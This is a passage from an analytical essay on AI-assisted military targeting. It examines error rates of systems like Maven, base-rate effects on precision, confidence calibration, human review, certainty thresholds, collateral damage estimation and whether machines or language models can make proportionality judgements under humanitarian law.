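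Confidence scores may not reveal this. According to Military Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right only about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021, though it reported 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, said it had been trained on the wrong data. An officer who accepted only identifications with at least 80% confidence would not have screened out these errors.

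Bad weather hides features and changes how they look. People involved with Maven told Probasco (2024, *Building the Tech Coalition*) that soldiers had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted, and had worked with the developers to improve it across a wider range of conditions. Such a decline is easier to notice in an exercise than in a war, because the organisers of an exercise know what is on the ground.

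Testing on clear daytime images can hide the problem. In *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) judged that an existing set of military drone images did not cover the variety of real conditions, so they created greyscale, thermal, night-vision and obscured versions to test recognition models on.

Enemies may also hide real equipment, which causes missed targets, or display decoys, which cause false alarms. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged, though he considers it effective in large offensives against targets in the open. His figure is a developer's estimate from the front and does not come from a controlled test.

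Some errors come from outdated data rather than image recognition. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the United States had created the coordinates for its strike on a school in Minab, Iran, from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. A program can match a stored record perfectly and still point to the wrong thing if the record is old.

The labels used to train and test these programs cause a less visible problem. Anyone who knows tanks can check the label "tank" against the picture, but nobody can check "fighter" that way. That label usually records an earlier judgement by an intelligence analyst, who may have relied on the same phone contacts and locations that the program will use. If analysts wrongly labelled some of an armed group's accountants as fighters, a program trained on their files would learn to repeat the mistake. A test based on those files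 would then count the mistake as a success, so a high score at recognising fighters may show only that the program agrees with past analysts.

### The published rates

The most quoted figure is that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Military Times repeated it in 2026, but it comes from a Bloomberg report of February 2024. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report, says that the numbers come from tests and that the analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps. It adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that the system's success rate fell in other environments. According to Military Times, the rate dropped below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

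Neither account gives the number of images, the mix of objects or the time the analysts had. Neither makes clear whether 60% is the share of real objects that Maven found or the share of its labels that were correct, and the two can differ widely. The comparison is still evidence that trained people did better than the software on the same kind of task at that time. It covers only object recognition, so it doesn't show how accurately either could tell fighters from civilians.

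An older accuracy figure for Maven is higher. The project's first algorithm went to the Middle East in December 2017 to analyse video from small reconnaissance drones. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy a week into combat trials. Those categories are broad, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the program could tell a tank from a truck.

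AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, gave Maven a grade of "C" in 2024. He said that every 90 days staff watch analysts as they confirm or correct the system's labels, then compare the results with a baseline from 2020, and that performance improved each time. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 personnel were using the system by September 2026. Maven may be much better now than it was when Bloomberg reported on it, but the number of users is not proof of that.

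The most detailed recent figures come from a European research project. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available detection models on 3,316 video frames that could not have been in the models' training data. The researchers recorded the frames at a military site in France and a testing facility in Norway, with snow, rain and trees partly hiding some objects.

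The models were scored on average precision, which combines the share of real objects a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct, across different confidence thresholds. In the more lenient version, a detection counts as correct if the model's box and the true box share at least half of the total area they cover. The best model scored 29.3% on this version. A stricter version also rewards closer matches, and on it no model reached 10% for small objects seen from the air (those filling less than a square of 32 by 32 pixels). For people who appeared large in the image, every model without extra training scored at least 58%.

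Liezenga and colleagues used models trained on civilian images to find out whether armies needed military data, and concluded that they did. Their results therefore do not estimate how well a fielded military system performs. Some low scores also reflect harmless errors, such as a box that left out a tank's gun barrel. Extra training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved the results for images taken from the air but worsened those for images taken from the ground.

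The test also did not measure whether a program could tell who may lawfully be attacked, which is the legal question that matters most. It used only two categories, "person" and "vehicle", and counted both cars and battle tanks as vehicles. A perfect score would have shown that a program could find every person in the picture, but not that it could tell soldiers from children.

### Whether machines could do better than soldiers

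Perfect recognition may be the wrong standard, because people also make terrible mistakes. In Trabucco and Heller's example from the war in Afghanistan, American soldiers expected an attack because there had been others in the area. They mistook women farmers for men because they saw no headscarves, which the women were using to carry cut grass, and they mistook the women's sickles for guns. The soldiers killed one woman and wounded four other people.

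Trabucco and Heller cite research that makes such errors less surprising. Misidentification by humans caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan, according to one study. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and fighting vehicles lost. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear impair performance, and gunners who expect to meet the enemy are more likely to see an unknown vehicle as hostile. In one experiment, people who had a gun to use were more likely to classify objects in other people's hands as guns.

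A machine does not get tired or frightened, and it can watch for longer than a soldier. An army can also risk losing a machine while waiting for better evidence. Trabucco and Heller also mention PatScan, a security product that reportedly identifies the type of weapon a person is carrying with nearly 95% accuracy. But PatScan scans people passing through a doorway or turnstile, which is much easier than scanning a battlefield, and it does not establish why a person has a weapon.

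The human errors are well documented, but the claim that machines would make fewer is still conjecture. Trabucco and Heller themselves say that no systematic comparison exists. They propose making one by listing the tasks that each legal rule requires, measuring how well people and machines perform them, and estimating how much each could improve.

One of their arguments seems too generous to machines. They say that an autonomous weapon would not assume that civilians are taking part in hostilities just because it expects to find the enemy in the area. But a program can learn a similar expectation if most of the armed men in its training data were labelled "fighter". It would then apply that expectation wherever the army used it, whereas one soldier's bias affects only the people he meets.

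The Maven tests do not show whether machines outperform soldiers either, because they compared software with trained analysts, not frightened infantrymen. Machines are most likely to outperform soldiers at recognising military vehicles quickly, in conditions like those they were trained on. To test whether they also do better at recognising which people may be attacked, researchers would need scenes in which they knew who had been a lawful target, and after many strikes even the army that fired does not know.

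## What does an accuracy figure tell the person who relies on it?

Suppose an army tested its program on people whose status it knew and found that the program classified about 95% of them correctly. An officer looking at a man the program has marked as a fighter might conclude that he is 95% likely to be one, when the real probability could be nearer 25%.

### From accuracy to precision

In a hypothetical district of 100,000 adults, 2,000 are fighters who may lawfully be attacked. A program screens everyone, correctly identifying 90% of the fighters and mistakenly marking 5% of the civilians as fighters.

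| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Civilians | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| Total | 6,700 | 93,300 | 100,000 |

The program is right about 94,900 people, which gives it an accuracy of about 95%. A program that marked nobody would score 98%, since it would be wrong only about the 2,000 fighters. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure when fighters are rare, and four other rates are more useful:

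- sensitivity is the share of fighters whom the program marks (90%);
- the false positive rate is the share of civilians whom it marks (5%);
- the base rate is the share of fighters in the population it screens (2%);
- precision is the share of marked people who are fighters (1,800 out of 6,700, or about 27%).

The officer needs the precision, because he sees only people the program has marked. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, derives it from the other three rates. If s is the sensitivity, f the false positive rate and b the base rate, then:

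precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

The numerator is the share of the population who are fighters and are marked. The denominator adds the share who are civilians and are marked. The fraction of marked people who are fighters is therefore 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or about 0.27.

Precision is low because there are 49 civilians for every fighter, so a 5% false positive rate produces more false marks than there are fighters. Cutting that rate to 0.5% would leave 490 false marks and raise precision to about 79%. Finding every fighter while the rate stayed at 5% would raise precision only to 29%.

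The base rate matters just as much. If the developer had tested the same program on equal numbers of fighters and civilians, its precision would have been about 95%. Its precision in the district differs only because the mix of fighters and civilians is different there.

*Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), an engineering paper on detecting damaged buildings, rearranges the formula to find the false positive rate that a given precision requires. With a base rate of 5%, a system that caught every damaged building would need a false positive rate below about 0.58% to reach 90% precision. To reach the same precision in the invented district, the program would need a rate of about 0.2%, or no more than 200 false positives among 98,000 civilians.

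Anyone told that a system has a 5% "error rate" should therefore ask what it is 5% of. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf 2025) uses "rate of false positives" both for the share of civilians whom a system marks and for the share of its marks that are wrong. Statisticians call the second the false discovery rate. In the district, the two figures are 5% and 73%. A post for the Lieber Institute attributes a 10% error rate to Lavender, an Israeli system, and that figure is usually taken as a share of the people marked.

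Real programs have searched for much rarer targets. *SKYNET Courier Detection via Machine Learning*, a leaked set of slides from the US National Security Agency, describes an attempt to find al-Qaeda couriers from Pakistani phone data. The false positive rate was 0.18% at a setting that missed half the couriers. According to Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), the agency was using the records of about 55 million people, so that rate could mean about 99,000 people wrongly marked. If 1,000 of the 55 million were couriers, a number invented here, the program would find 500 of them, and about 0.5% of the people it marked would be couriers.

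Even those rates had a weak basis. The agency could test the system on phone identifiers for only seven known couriers, and it assumed that 100,000 randomly chosen identifiers belonged to non-targets. The system apparently flagged Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, who often travelled to conflict areas to report. The case shows poor screening, but not necessarily wrongful strikes. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* points out that outsiders do not know what the agency did with the results, and that the government did not seem to treat every match as a threat.

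Collecting more data on each person may not help. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, describes a hypothetical system that tracks 1,000 attributes, such as places visited and payments made. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10<sup>35</sup>. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, it will flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million, because the average innocent person matches five by chance.

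That calculation assumes everyone is equally likely to match each attribute. Someone who lives beside an army base might be twice as likely to match each one. He would then match ten on average, and his chance of reaching 15 would be about 8%, several hundred times higher than other people's. The false positive rate can therefore be low for the whole city but far higher on his street.

### What a reviewer adds

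Suppose an analyst now reviews all 6,700 marks in the district and confirms 95% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Her review clears 3,920 civilians and 90 fighters. That leaves 1,710 fighters and 980 civilians marked, so precision rises from 27% to about 64%.

A different analyst sees only the evidence the program used. He also passes 95% of the correct marks, but the evidence that misled the program misleads him too, and he passes 80% of the wrong ones. His list has 1,710 fighters and 3,920 civilians, so its precision is about 30%, hardly better than with no review.

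Her review is more informative because her errors are independent of the program's, meaning that she is no more likely to mistake a civilian for a fighter if the program has wrongly marked that civilian. Bayes' rule then lets us multiply the odds at each check. The odds that a random adult in the district is a fighter are 1 to 49. A mark multiplies them by 18, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. Her approval multiplies them by another 4.75 (95% divided by 20%), for final odds of 85.5 to 49. His approval would multiply them by only about 1.2.

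An analyst who wrongly approves 20% of randomly chosen civilians as targets in a test may approve a much larger share of the civilians the program has marked as fighters, since they tend to be the ones who look most like fighters. An army would have to test her on the program's own mistakes to learn how often she would catch them. Adding a third reviewer with the same file would not help much, because he would probably approve the same people.

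According to Wolf, a reviewer can catch errors by re-examining the program's data and asking whether the result looks right, or by applying a feature that the program did not use. The new feature is more likely to be independent, unless it shares an innocent explanation with the old ones. For the man who grew up beside an army base, a drone video of him baking bread every morning would be a better check than a list of his friends. Re-examining the old data can still catch a wrong phone number or an outdated address.

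The pass rates here are invented, and how often real people follow wrong advice is a matter for experiments.

### What a confidence score means

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes outputs that would give a percentage certainty that a model has identified a particular militant. Such a score is calibrated if it matches the actual frequency, so that, for example, 70% of all the people who score 70% are militants.

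Calibration alone does not make a score useful. If 2% of the adults in a district were fighters, a program that gave every adult a score of 2% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help anyone identify the fighters.

The average for a group can also mislead. If an army marks everyone who scores at least 70% and most of them score 95%, over 90% of its marks may be correct. A man who scored 70% still has a 30% chance of being a civilian. An officer deciding about him needs that man's score, not the precision of the whole list.

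A score calibrated in one region can be wrong in another. Suppose engineers calibrated the program where one adult in five was a fighter, and the army then used it in the invented district, where one in fifty is. Evidence that scored 70% in the old region would indicate only about a 16% probability that a person in the new one is a fighter. In the old region, that evidence raised the odds from 1:4 to 7:3, a factor of about 9.3. Multiplying the district's odds of 1:49 by 9.3 gives a probability of about 16%.

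This happens even if fighters and civilians behave as they did before. Engineers could correct for it if they knew the new base rate, but in an insurgency the army is often still trying to find out how many fighters there are.

Behaviour may also change. An article in Just Security notes that the assumptions behind such systems depend on context. A rule that treats any aircraft flying faster than 300 knots as a threat will also flag airliners. The article cites reports that regularly changing one's phone number was one of the indicators used to classify people in Gaza as combatants. In a town where bombing has displaced most families and people borrow whatever phone still works, changing numbers would be very weak evidence. Adjusting the base rate would not fix this, so the engineers would need new cases from that town for which they knew whether each person was a fighter.

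A US Air Force program reported 90% confidence but was right about 25% of the time. An officer cannot see this gap between confidence and accuracy on the screen, which shows the same 90% whether or not the figure is well calibrated.

### More targets, more mistakes

Precision is a rate, so the number of people wrongly killed also depends on how many strikes the army carries out. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 targets a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. He offers the numbers only as an illustration, and he worries mainly about the destruction that lawful strikes on this scale could cause. At those rates, if one target in ten is wrong and the army strikes every target, the human process leads to 10 wrongful strikes a year and the AI system to 1,825. If the AI system made half as many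 errors per target, it would still lead to over 900. Its error rate would have to fall to about one in 1,800 to bring the number down to 10.

Faster targeting might shorten the war or replace shelling that would have killed more civilians, as a defender of the system could argue, but the error rate per target is not evidence of either.

The error rate would also probably rise over time. The invented district has 2,000 fighters, enough for 40 days at 50 strikes a day. To keep up that pace, an army would have to start accepting weaker matches. In Wolf's hypothetical example, 99% of people who match a profile completely are fighters, but only half of all fighters match it completely. If the army accepts a 90% match, it will find more fighters but also mark more civilians.

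Reviewing the marks also takes time. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), a survey of intrusion detection in computer networks, cites a rate of 12 alerts an hour for each analyst, or five minutes per alert. At that rate, one analyst would need about 560 hours to review the district's 6,700 marks and would spend about 410 of those hours on civilians. Five minutes is probably too short to establish whether someone belongs to an armed group, so a proper review would take far longer.

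The number of strikes also affects which precautions are worth taking. Wolf argues that halving the errors brings a large humanitarian benefit if two marks in ten are wrong, and a much smaller one if one in a hundred is wrong. That is true for each target, but at 50 strikes a day, halving even the lower rate would spare about 90 people a year.

### How sure is sure enough

Even a well-calibrated probability does not settle whether to strike. A simple way to connect the two is to compare expected gains and losses. Let p be the probability that the person is a lawful target, B the benefit of a correct strike and C the cost of a wrongful one, both compared with holding fire. The strike has a positive expected value if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. Rearranging gives:

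p > C / (B + C)

If a wrongful strike is as bad as a correct one is good, p must exceed 50%, which is Norway's "more likely than not". If it is nine times as bad, p must exceed 90%. In the invented district, a strike based on the program's mark alone would meet the threshold only if killing a fighter were worth at least 2.7 times as much as avoiding a civilian's death.

The formula compares striking now with never striking, but the officer can often wait, so passing the threshold does not make further checks unnecessary. Suppose a wrongful strike is four times as bad as a correct one is good, which puts the threshold at 80%, and the officer is 90% sure that the man is a combatant. If a little more surveillance would settle who the man is, waiting is still better unless there is more than about a 44% chance that the man will get away.

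Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, propose a fuller version of this comparison as an account of the law. They hold that an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable. They weigh the value of the attacker's intended effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, against the harm to civilians or civilian objects if the target has been misidentified, multiplied by the probability of that harm. The probability of achieving the effect depends on three things: whether the identification is correct, whether the strike will kill or damage the target, and how closely that death or damage is connected to the effect.

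They note that in a strike on a person, the probability of killing him is usually the same whether he is a fighter or a civilian, so it cancels out. If his death would also be certain to produce the desired effect, their comparison reduces to the simple threshold. If the link between his death and that effect is weaker, the threshold rises. Suppose the aim is to disrupt an armed group by killing its commander, but a capable deputy would soon take over, so the strike would achieve only half the intended effect. With B equal to C, the officer would need to be 67% sure instead of 50%.

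Under this sliding standard, the same doubt might permit an attack on an important commander but rule out one on a low-level fighter. Sari relies on their argument when he rejects a fixed threshold. The argument also has some support in the ICRC's guidance on direct participation, which they quote. Under that guidance, the standard of doubt must take account of the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake would do to the attacker's forces or to protected people.

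Schmitt and Schauss do not want anyone to apply their formulas mechanically. They say nobody can express the value of an attack mathematically, and they decline to say how much certainty is enough.

The main difficulty with the sliding standard is that its formula sets no lower limit on the threshold. Suppose an army knows that one of ten men is a commander but not which one, and that it gives killing him ten times the weight it gives to avoiding a civilian death. The threshold would be about 9%. Each man has a 10% chance of being the commander, so the standard would let the army attack all ten. This is very hard to reconcile with the rule that a person must be considered a civilian in case of doubt.

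Schmitt and Schauss defend their approach by comparing it with proportionality, and they could reply that this rule already allows an army to bomb a building that contains a commander and nine civilians if the commander is important enough. But proportionality concerns bystanders to an attack on a lawful target, whereas the army in this example would be aiming at men who are each 90% likely to be civilians. The prohibition on attacking civilians makes no exception for cases where the possible military gain is large enough. Schmitt and Schauss accept that an attack may not rest on speculation, but that limit is not part of their formula.

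Schmitt and Schauss discuss an alternative by the legal scholar Adil Haque, under which an attacker must always reasonably believe that the person is a combatant, on evidence that clearly outweighs the evidence to the contrary. The required certainty rises quickly from that minimum as the target's importance falls, reaching near-certainty for someone who does only minor administrative work for an armed group. Haque's reason is that killing an innocent person is morally worse than sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill. Schmitt and Schauss object that this principle comes from outside the law.

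Other objections apply to any attempt to put a value on lives. Proportionality has no common measure for military benefit and civilian harm, and writing them as B and C in a formula does not supply one. The attacker also chooses both values and has a strong incentive to overrate the benefit. The Dutch think tank HCSS, in *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), argues that numerical considerations often overshadow humanitarian ones in targeting, and that AI may deepen the "illusion of precision warfare".

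An army that strikes on a score is weighing wrongful strikes against correct ones, even if it refuses to do this arithmetic. Striking everyone who scores above 70% treats a wrongful strike as about 2.3 times as bad as a correct one is good. Writing that ratio down at least lets someone challenge it. The formula is most defensible as a reason to demand more certainty than the legal minimum when the target matters little. It should not be used to justify going below that minimum, however important the target is.

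## Can a machine's estimate replace a proportionality judgement?

An officer who is certain that the man in the house is a fighter still has to decide whether bombing him would kill too many civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists weighing expected civilian harm among the decisions that armed forces are rapidly bringing AI into. Software can forecast some of the facts the officer needs, but it is much less clear that it can determine whether the strike is proportionate.

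### What the rule asks

Proportionality combines two forecasts, of civilian harm and of military advantage, with a judgement about whether the harm is excessive.

Many lawyers count foreseeable knock-on effects as civilian harm, along with direct deaths, injuries and damage. Georgetown Law's *Introduction to IHL Series* discusses attacks on electricity grids, which may do disproportionate harm because civilians need power to survive. A bomb on a substation at night might kill nobody nearby but leave a city without heating in winter. A program that counted only deaths at the target would estimate the civilian harm as zero.

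The military advantage must be "concrete and direct", which lawyers generally take to mean identifiable and fairly closely connected to the attack. Killing a commander hours before he is due to lead an assault meets this standard more easily than killing him in the hope of lowering his group's morale. Estimating the advantage also requires prediction, because the assault might go ahead under his deputy.

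The treaty does not define "excessive". The usual test is whether a reasonable military commander, with the information available at the time, would have expected excessive harm. Reasonable commanders may disagree about a particular strike, but the test still rules out some answers.

### How staff forecast civilian deaths

To make a collateral damage estimate, staff work out how far the weapon's blast and fragments will reach, which buildings lie within that distance, how well those buildings would protect people, and how many civilians will be inside at the time. In simplified form, the number of expected deaths is the sum, over every place the weapon affects, of:

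civilians present × chance that a person there is killed

Software supplies many of these inputs. Jessica Dorsey's *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) describes several American tools. The Collateral Damage Estimation Tool, nicknamed "Bugsplat", uses imagery and other data to estimate possible civilian harm. The Population Density Reference Table projects how many civilians are likely to be in an area. Other programs help staff measure a target's coordinates and choose a weapon. Machine learning could add counts of people based on drone video or phone signals.

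Each input to the estimate can be wrong. A bomb may miss its target or set off ammunition that nobody knew was in a cellar. Dorsey notes that the models often leave out such secondary explosions. A program that mistakes mud brick for reinforced concrete will underestimate the chance that a house collapses, and an aerial photograph does not show a basement.

The number of people present is probably the least certain input, because it changes by the hour. A density table gives an average for a type of area, so if fighting has driven half a town's residents into the homes of the other half, its estimates will be too high for the empty streets and too low for the crowded ones. Counts based on phone signals miss small children. Drone video shows who entered a house during filming, but not who was already inside.

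### Two people or seven

In the invented case at the start, the program predicts that bombing the house will kill two civilians, but a family of seven is asleep on the ground floor. If the program counted people by their phones, it would have counted the parents and missed their five children, who have no phones.

The officer can choose between two bombs. The larger one has a 95% chance of killing the fighter upstairs, and it would bring down the house and kill everyone else in it. The smaller one has a 70% chance of killing him and a 20% chance of killing each person downstairs.

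| | Expected civilian deaths if two are present | Expected civilian deaths if seven are present |
|---|---|---|
| Larger bomb | 2 | 7 |
| Smaller bomb | 0.4 | 1.4 |

According to the program, the smaller bomb would spare 1.6 civilians on average, and the officer may think this too few to justify a much greater risk that the fighter survives. It would actually spare 5.6. The miscount also affects his decision whether to wait. He expects the fighter to leave within twenty minutes, and waiting would remove the danger to everyone in the house, but he is less likely to risk losing the fighter to protect two people than to protect seven.

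The wrong count has therefore distorted two decisions before the officer considers proportionality. Both fall under the duty to take feasible precautions, which applies even if the harm would not be excessive. If he then judges that two deaths are not excessive, his reasoning may be sound even though the forecast was wrong. Whether he acted lawfully depends partly on whether he could reasonably have expected more people to be there, for example because he knew most houses on the street held large families.

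The error may also go unnoticed afterwards. Analysts who assess the strike only from the air will see a collapsed roof. They may record two civilian deaths because that was the forecast, and the program's developers may then count the strike as a success.

A single figure can mislead even if it is a correct average. Suppose there is a three in four chance that no civilians are at home and a one in four chance that eight are. The average is two, but the actual number is either zero or eight. An officer who saw only the average would have no reason to think that one look through a window could settle the matter.

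### Why a cut-off value is not a legal test

Some armies have set a non-combatant cut-off value, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs approval from someone more senior. If the cut-off in the invented case were three, the officer could approve the strike himself on the program's count. With the five children included, he would have had to refer it upwards, so the error in the count also changes who makes the decision.

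Dorsey says the United States introduced these values in 2011. She also cites reports of a threshold of thirty in Operation Iraqi Freedom, which had ended by then, so the practice seems to be older. In the later campaign against Islamic State, the values varied with the type of target and the density of the area, and some were zero. The Pentagon had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018, saying they were ineffective, but Dorsey thinks they still influence allied forces. Israeli forces reportedly set similar allowances in Gaza.

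A cut-off limits expected civilian casualties without accounting for the military advantage of the particular strike, so it cannot show that a strike is proportionate. One expected death might be excessive if the target is a cook who occasionally carries messages for an armed group, while four might not be if the target is about to fire a rocket at a crowded market. A low number also does not excuse an attacker who could have spared those people by waiting. Dorsey cites the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn, who explains that the cut-off values were meant to make commanders refer decisions to their superiors, not to determine how much harm was lawful.

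Used in that way, a cut-off can protect civilians by bringing in someone with more experience and perhaps better intelligence. Dorsey worries that the number becomes an anchor, a starting figure that pulls later judgements towards it. A commander who may approve up to three deaths on his own authority could come to see three deaths as normal for a strike.

### From Vietnam to present systems

Dorsey treats cut-off values as one stage in a long effort to turn judgements about war into numbers. She begins with Vietnam, where the United States used the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure how far it had pacified the countryside. It scored enemy presence and government control, but subjective inputs and manipulated data made the scores a poor guide to conditions in the villages. Critics later used the term "McNamara fallacy" for the underlying mistake of treating what can be measured as all that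 matters.

Collateral damage estimation also began in this period, dealing at first mainly with infrastructure and later with civilian deaths. Towards the end of the century, American planners adopted "network-centric warfare", which linked sensors, commanders and weapons so that forces could act faster. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used algorithms to pick out suspicious patterns of behaviour and expanded its tools for estimating casualties. In Dorsey's account, AI-enabled decision support continues these developments at greater speed and scale.

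She argues that the habit of counting has changed how armed forces use the law. Proportionality should be a last safeguard, applied only if some civilian harm remains likely after the attacker has taken every feasible precaution. Setting a number for acceptable harm encourages staff to ask whether two deaths fall within it before they ask how to avoid them.

The history makes this danger plausible, but it does not show that counting made attacks more harmful. A commander without an estimate may assume that a house is empty. Dorsey accepts that estimates can support a judgement, and she recommends comparing forecasts of harm with what happened, which would require more careful counting as well as more deliberation. Her argument is stronger against treating an estimate as permission to attack than against having one.

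### What a recommendation replaces

The legal scholar Taylor Woodcock distinguishes between systems that supply information for a proportionality assessment and systems that recommend an answer. The first kind might report that seven people are in a house, and the second that a strike on it is 83% likely to be proportionate.

Woodcock argues that recommendation systems are unfit for proportionality judgements because they change the legal reasoning. Proportionality is a standard rather than a fixed rule like a speed limit, so applying it means deciding which facts about an attack matter and how much. A machine-learning system instead compares the attack with patterns in its training data. Even if it reached the same answer as a careful commander, it would have done so by a different process, and a commander who adopted its answer would be deciding whether to accept a prediction instead of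 weighing those facts. Woodcock adds that the judgement involves valuing human life, which statistical analysis does not do.

One could reply that commanders already take recommendations from legal advisers, who also learn from past cases. Woodcock's own account of legal reasoning as a shared practice leaves room for such advice. But a commander can ask an adviser why two deaths would be acceptable, and the answer may reveal that the adviser did not know about the children. The 83% figure comes with no reasons he could challenge. A language model could give reasons in fluent prose, but he would still need to know whether they were sound and based on the facts of this strike.

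Woodcock is also wary of systems that only supply information, because a program that lists the fighter's rank and past attacks in detail but reduces the household to a number influences the judgement before the officer starts weighing the two. This seems right, but the same problem affects human intelligence reports. Armies can partly correct it by changing what the program displays, though that would not turn a recommendation into the officer's own judgement.

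### When the target is not yet known

Sari argues that an operator cannot have completed a proportionality assessment when she activates a searching weapon, just as she cannot have completed verification. The harm and the advantage both depend on what the target is, where it is and what surrounds it. If she sends a weapon to find mobile air-defence launchers, it might find one in an empty field or one parked beside a clinic, and the two strikes would need different assessments.

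The same reasoning applies to some precautions. The operator cannot finish minimising the harm from a strike, or choosing the least harmful of several similar targets, until the weapon has found the candidates. Sari sees three ways to comply:

- The weapon can send what it has found back to a human, who makes the assessment. This slows the attack.
- The weapon can make the assessment itself. Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI cannot make the contextual and value-based judgements this requires.
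- The weapon can break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians or their property. This demands less of the technology but greatly limits the weapon's usefulness, since it is hard to find a target with no civilian property nearby.

An operator can sometimes judge proportionality in advance by assessing the worst case instead of the actual one. If she has good evidence that no strike in the area could kill more than one civilian, and that destroying even the least valuable launcher would justify that risk, she can conclude that no strike there would be excessive. Her conclusion holds only while the evidence does, and a bus full of evacuees entering the area could invalidate it. She would also not have met her duty to minimise harm, because assessing the worst case does not establish whether the strike could have been delayed until the bus passed.

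Sari's third option is the most realistic for a weapon that must act alone, because it requires detecting whether civilians are present instead of judging whether harm to them would be excessive. The detection must still be accurate, and the weapon may be no better than the phone-counting program at finding children asleep indoors.

### Attempts to compute the rule

Some researchers think that software could apply the legal tests themselves. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, propose a system that learns to predict the results of an attack and then passes those predictions through explicit legal rules. They write proportionality as:

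IH / MA ≤ p

Here IH is incidental harm to civilians, MA is military advantage and p is the threshold of excessiveness, above which an attack is illegal. To obtain the values, human annotators would score the possible results of attacks, and a model would learn from those scores to rate new results. The system would then weight each rating by the probability of the result.

The design partly answers Woodcock's worry about opacity, since anyone could see which test a proposed attack had failed. But even when the explicit rule is applied correctly, an attack that should fail can pass if the part of the system that counts people makes an error. Suppose the model rates the death of the fighter in the invented case at 20, counts each civilian death as 1, and uses a threshold of 0.2. The larger bomb passes on the program's count, with a score of 2/20, or 0.1, but would fail on the correct count,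 which gives 7/20, or 0.35.

An officer who relies on the formula also leaves the hardest judgement to other people, although the result may look to him like a calculation. The annotators decide how much a commander's death is worth compared with a child's, and whoever sets p decides how much harm is too much. They do this before the strike, without knowing the place or the people it will harm.

Another proposed rule, for the duty to minimise harm, selects the option with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. Suppose a small bomb would kill two civilians for an advantage of 10, and a larger one would kill three for an advantage of 16. The ratios are 0.20 and about 0.19, so the system would choose the larger bomb. The law allows an attacker to consider lost military advantage, but it does not require him to maximise advantage per civilian death. If the small bomb were enough for the task,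 the larger one would kill a third civilian unnecessarily.

Kwik and colleagues present their framework as exploratory and do not claim that every part of it could be built. They acknowledge that a machine has to represent harm and advantage as quantities, although human commanders do not.

In *Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, Maathuis (2026) trained two models using Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from rewards which action to prefer in each situation. The situations described injuries, deaths, damage to objects and military advantage, and the second model also included psychological harm. Maathuis reports that the approach is valuable for classifying outcomes as proportional or disproportional within each model's set of scenarios.

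Since the researcher chose the rules that the models encode, this result is evidence that a program can learn those rules, but not that they draw the legal line in the right place. The models' assessments also depend on what their designer decided to count as harm, so a strike that terrifies a whole district could pass the first model and fail the second.

### Tests of language models

Language models can read a description of an attack and discuss it, so they might seem better suited to this work. Tests published in 2025 and 2026 had mixed results, and they measured different abilities.

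*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military documents about the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. Claude, GPT and Gemini models drafted the questions, and people checked them. Models from these three families were also tested, and they might find questions drafted by their own family easier. The researchers tried to reduce this risk by basing each question on the exact text of a rule and giving every model the questions from all three families. The best models, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, averaged 95.4% across the categories, and the weakest averaged 81.1%. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33%.

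One sample question describes an attack that will probably kill or injure 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage, and asks what the main constraint is. The correct answer is that the harm must not be excessive and that the attacker must take feasible precautions. One wrong answer is that all civilian casualties are forbidden, and the other is that they are permitted without restriction. A model can answer correctly just by knowing the rule, and the question doesn't give enough information to decide whether 15 casualties would be excessive. A sample question from the category called "Proportionality and Necessity" tests a different rule with a similar name, which limits how much force a unit may use in self-defence. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model can assess an attack.

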